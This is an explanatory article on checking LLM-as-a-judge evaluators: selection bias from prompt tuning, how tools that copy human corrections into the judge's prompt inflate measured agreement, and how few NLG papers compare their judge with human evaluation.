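Using many labels reduces selection bias. By the formula given earlier, the best of 4,480 equally good judges with independent errors would score about 9 points too high on 400 instructions, while the best of 400 would score only about 2.5 points too high on 3,548. The published test scores are free of this bias, but Salinas and colleagues don't list the winners' selection scores, which would show how large it was.

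The test scores are trustworthy, but they don't show that tuning the prompt improved agreement. Earlier in the same study, Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters reached 0.45, 0.48 and 0.50 with an untuned default prompt. Those figures come from a different sample of instructions, so the match with the tuned judges may be a coincidence. Running the same models with the default prompt on the 3,000 test instructions would have isolated the benefit of tuning. The clearer benefit is the lower cost, less than half that of the Arena-Hard judge for nearly the same agreement.

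Results were more encouraging on the test set of PandaLM, a model trained specifically for judging. The tuned judges reached agreements of 0.67, 0.78 and 0.76, compared with 0.67 for both GPT-4 and the largest PandaLM model. The researchers had chosen their judges using a different dataset, so the choice evidently worked beyond that dataset.

One prompt option was a fixed labelled example about the square root of 81. Among the large models, more of the 100 best configurations included the example than omitted it, but small models did better without it. The researchers based this analysis on the first 400 instructions, so it shows which options tended to do well but doesn't measure their effect precisely.

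### Corrections that return to the prompt

Some commercial tools automatically turn human corrections into labelled examples. In LangSmith, a tool for testing applications built on language models, a reviewer who disagrees with the judge enters a different score. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* explains that LangSmith adds the corrected item to the judge's prompt on later runs. The prompt holds five corrections by default, chosen at random if there are more. LangChain's *How to audit evaluator scores* says that the example also includes the reviewer's explanation.

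This is harmless when the judge grades a stream of new responses, because a correction can affect only later verdicts, as in the shop-chatbot experiment. But developers also rerun such judges on fixed datasets after every change. The guide to few-shot examples doesn't mention excluding corrected items from later runs, so a judge can receive the right verdict on the response it is grading.

Copied corrections inflate agreement more than the same number of randomly chosen labels, because every correction is for an item the judge got wrong. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 40 of 50 responses and a reviewer corrects the other 10. The tool puts five of these corrections into the prompt, and the developer runs the judge on the same 50 responses. If the judge copies those five verdicts and changes nothing else, agreement rises from 80% to 90%. Copying five labels drawn at random from the 50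 would raise it only to 82% on average, because the judge already agreed with most of them.

LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* recommends tracking the judge's agreement with human reviewers as corrections accumulate. Rising agreement shows that the judge has improved only if each measurement uses responses that weren't in the prompt. Reviewers should score those responses before they see the judge's score.

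Corrections are also an unrepresentative set of examples. If the judge is too lenient, nearly all of them will be rejections. Using them might correct the leniency, but the experiments with different proportions of accepted and rejected examples are a reason to check the effect on both false acceptances and false rejections.

Other tools and guides allow the same mistake. Splunk's Autotune feature rewrites a judge's prompt using collected feedback and can then recompute past results. Those results may include the responses that people gave feedback on, so better agreement on them is weak evidence of a better judge. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends putting a few expert-labelled samples into the prompt and then testing the judge against the experts. That test is sound as long as it excludes those samples.

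### How many papers check their judge

Published research often does not check the judge against human evaluation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. It analysed 3,334 papers on generating text, of which 679 used a language model as a judge. Only 254 papers compared the judge with human evaluation.

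The study's summary reports that fewer than 8% of all 3,334 papers compared a judge with people, but most of those papers didn't use a judge. Among those that did, 37.4% made the comparison. In 2025 alone, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% compared one with people, or about one in three of those with a judge.

Another 179 papers used both a judge and human evaluation without comparing them. Of these, 76% had measured at least one quality both ways, so they could have made the comparison with little extra work. The counts are approximate, because the language model used to find comparisons agreed with human readers on 89% of a sample of 90 papers.

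A comparison with people doesn't guarantee that the labels were new to the judge. In some of the 254 papers, researchers may have tuned the prompt on the same labels they used to check it. In their checklist, Yang and colleagues ask researchers to report the judge's agreement with human labels for each quality. They don't ask where the prompt's examples came from, how many prompts the researchers tried or whether the researchers had used the labels before.
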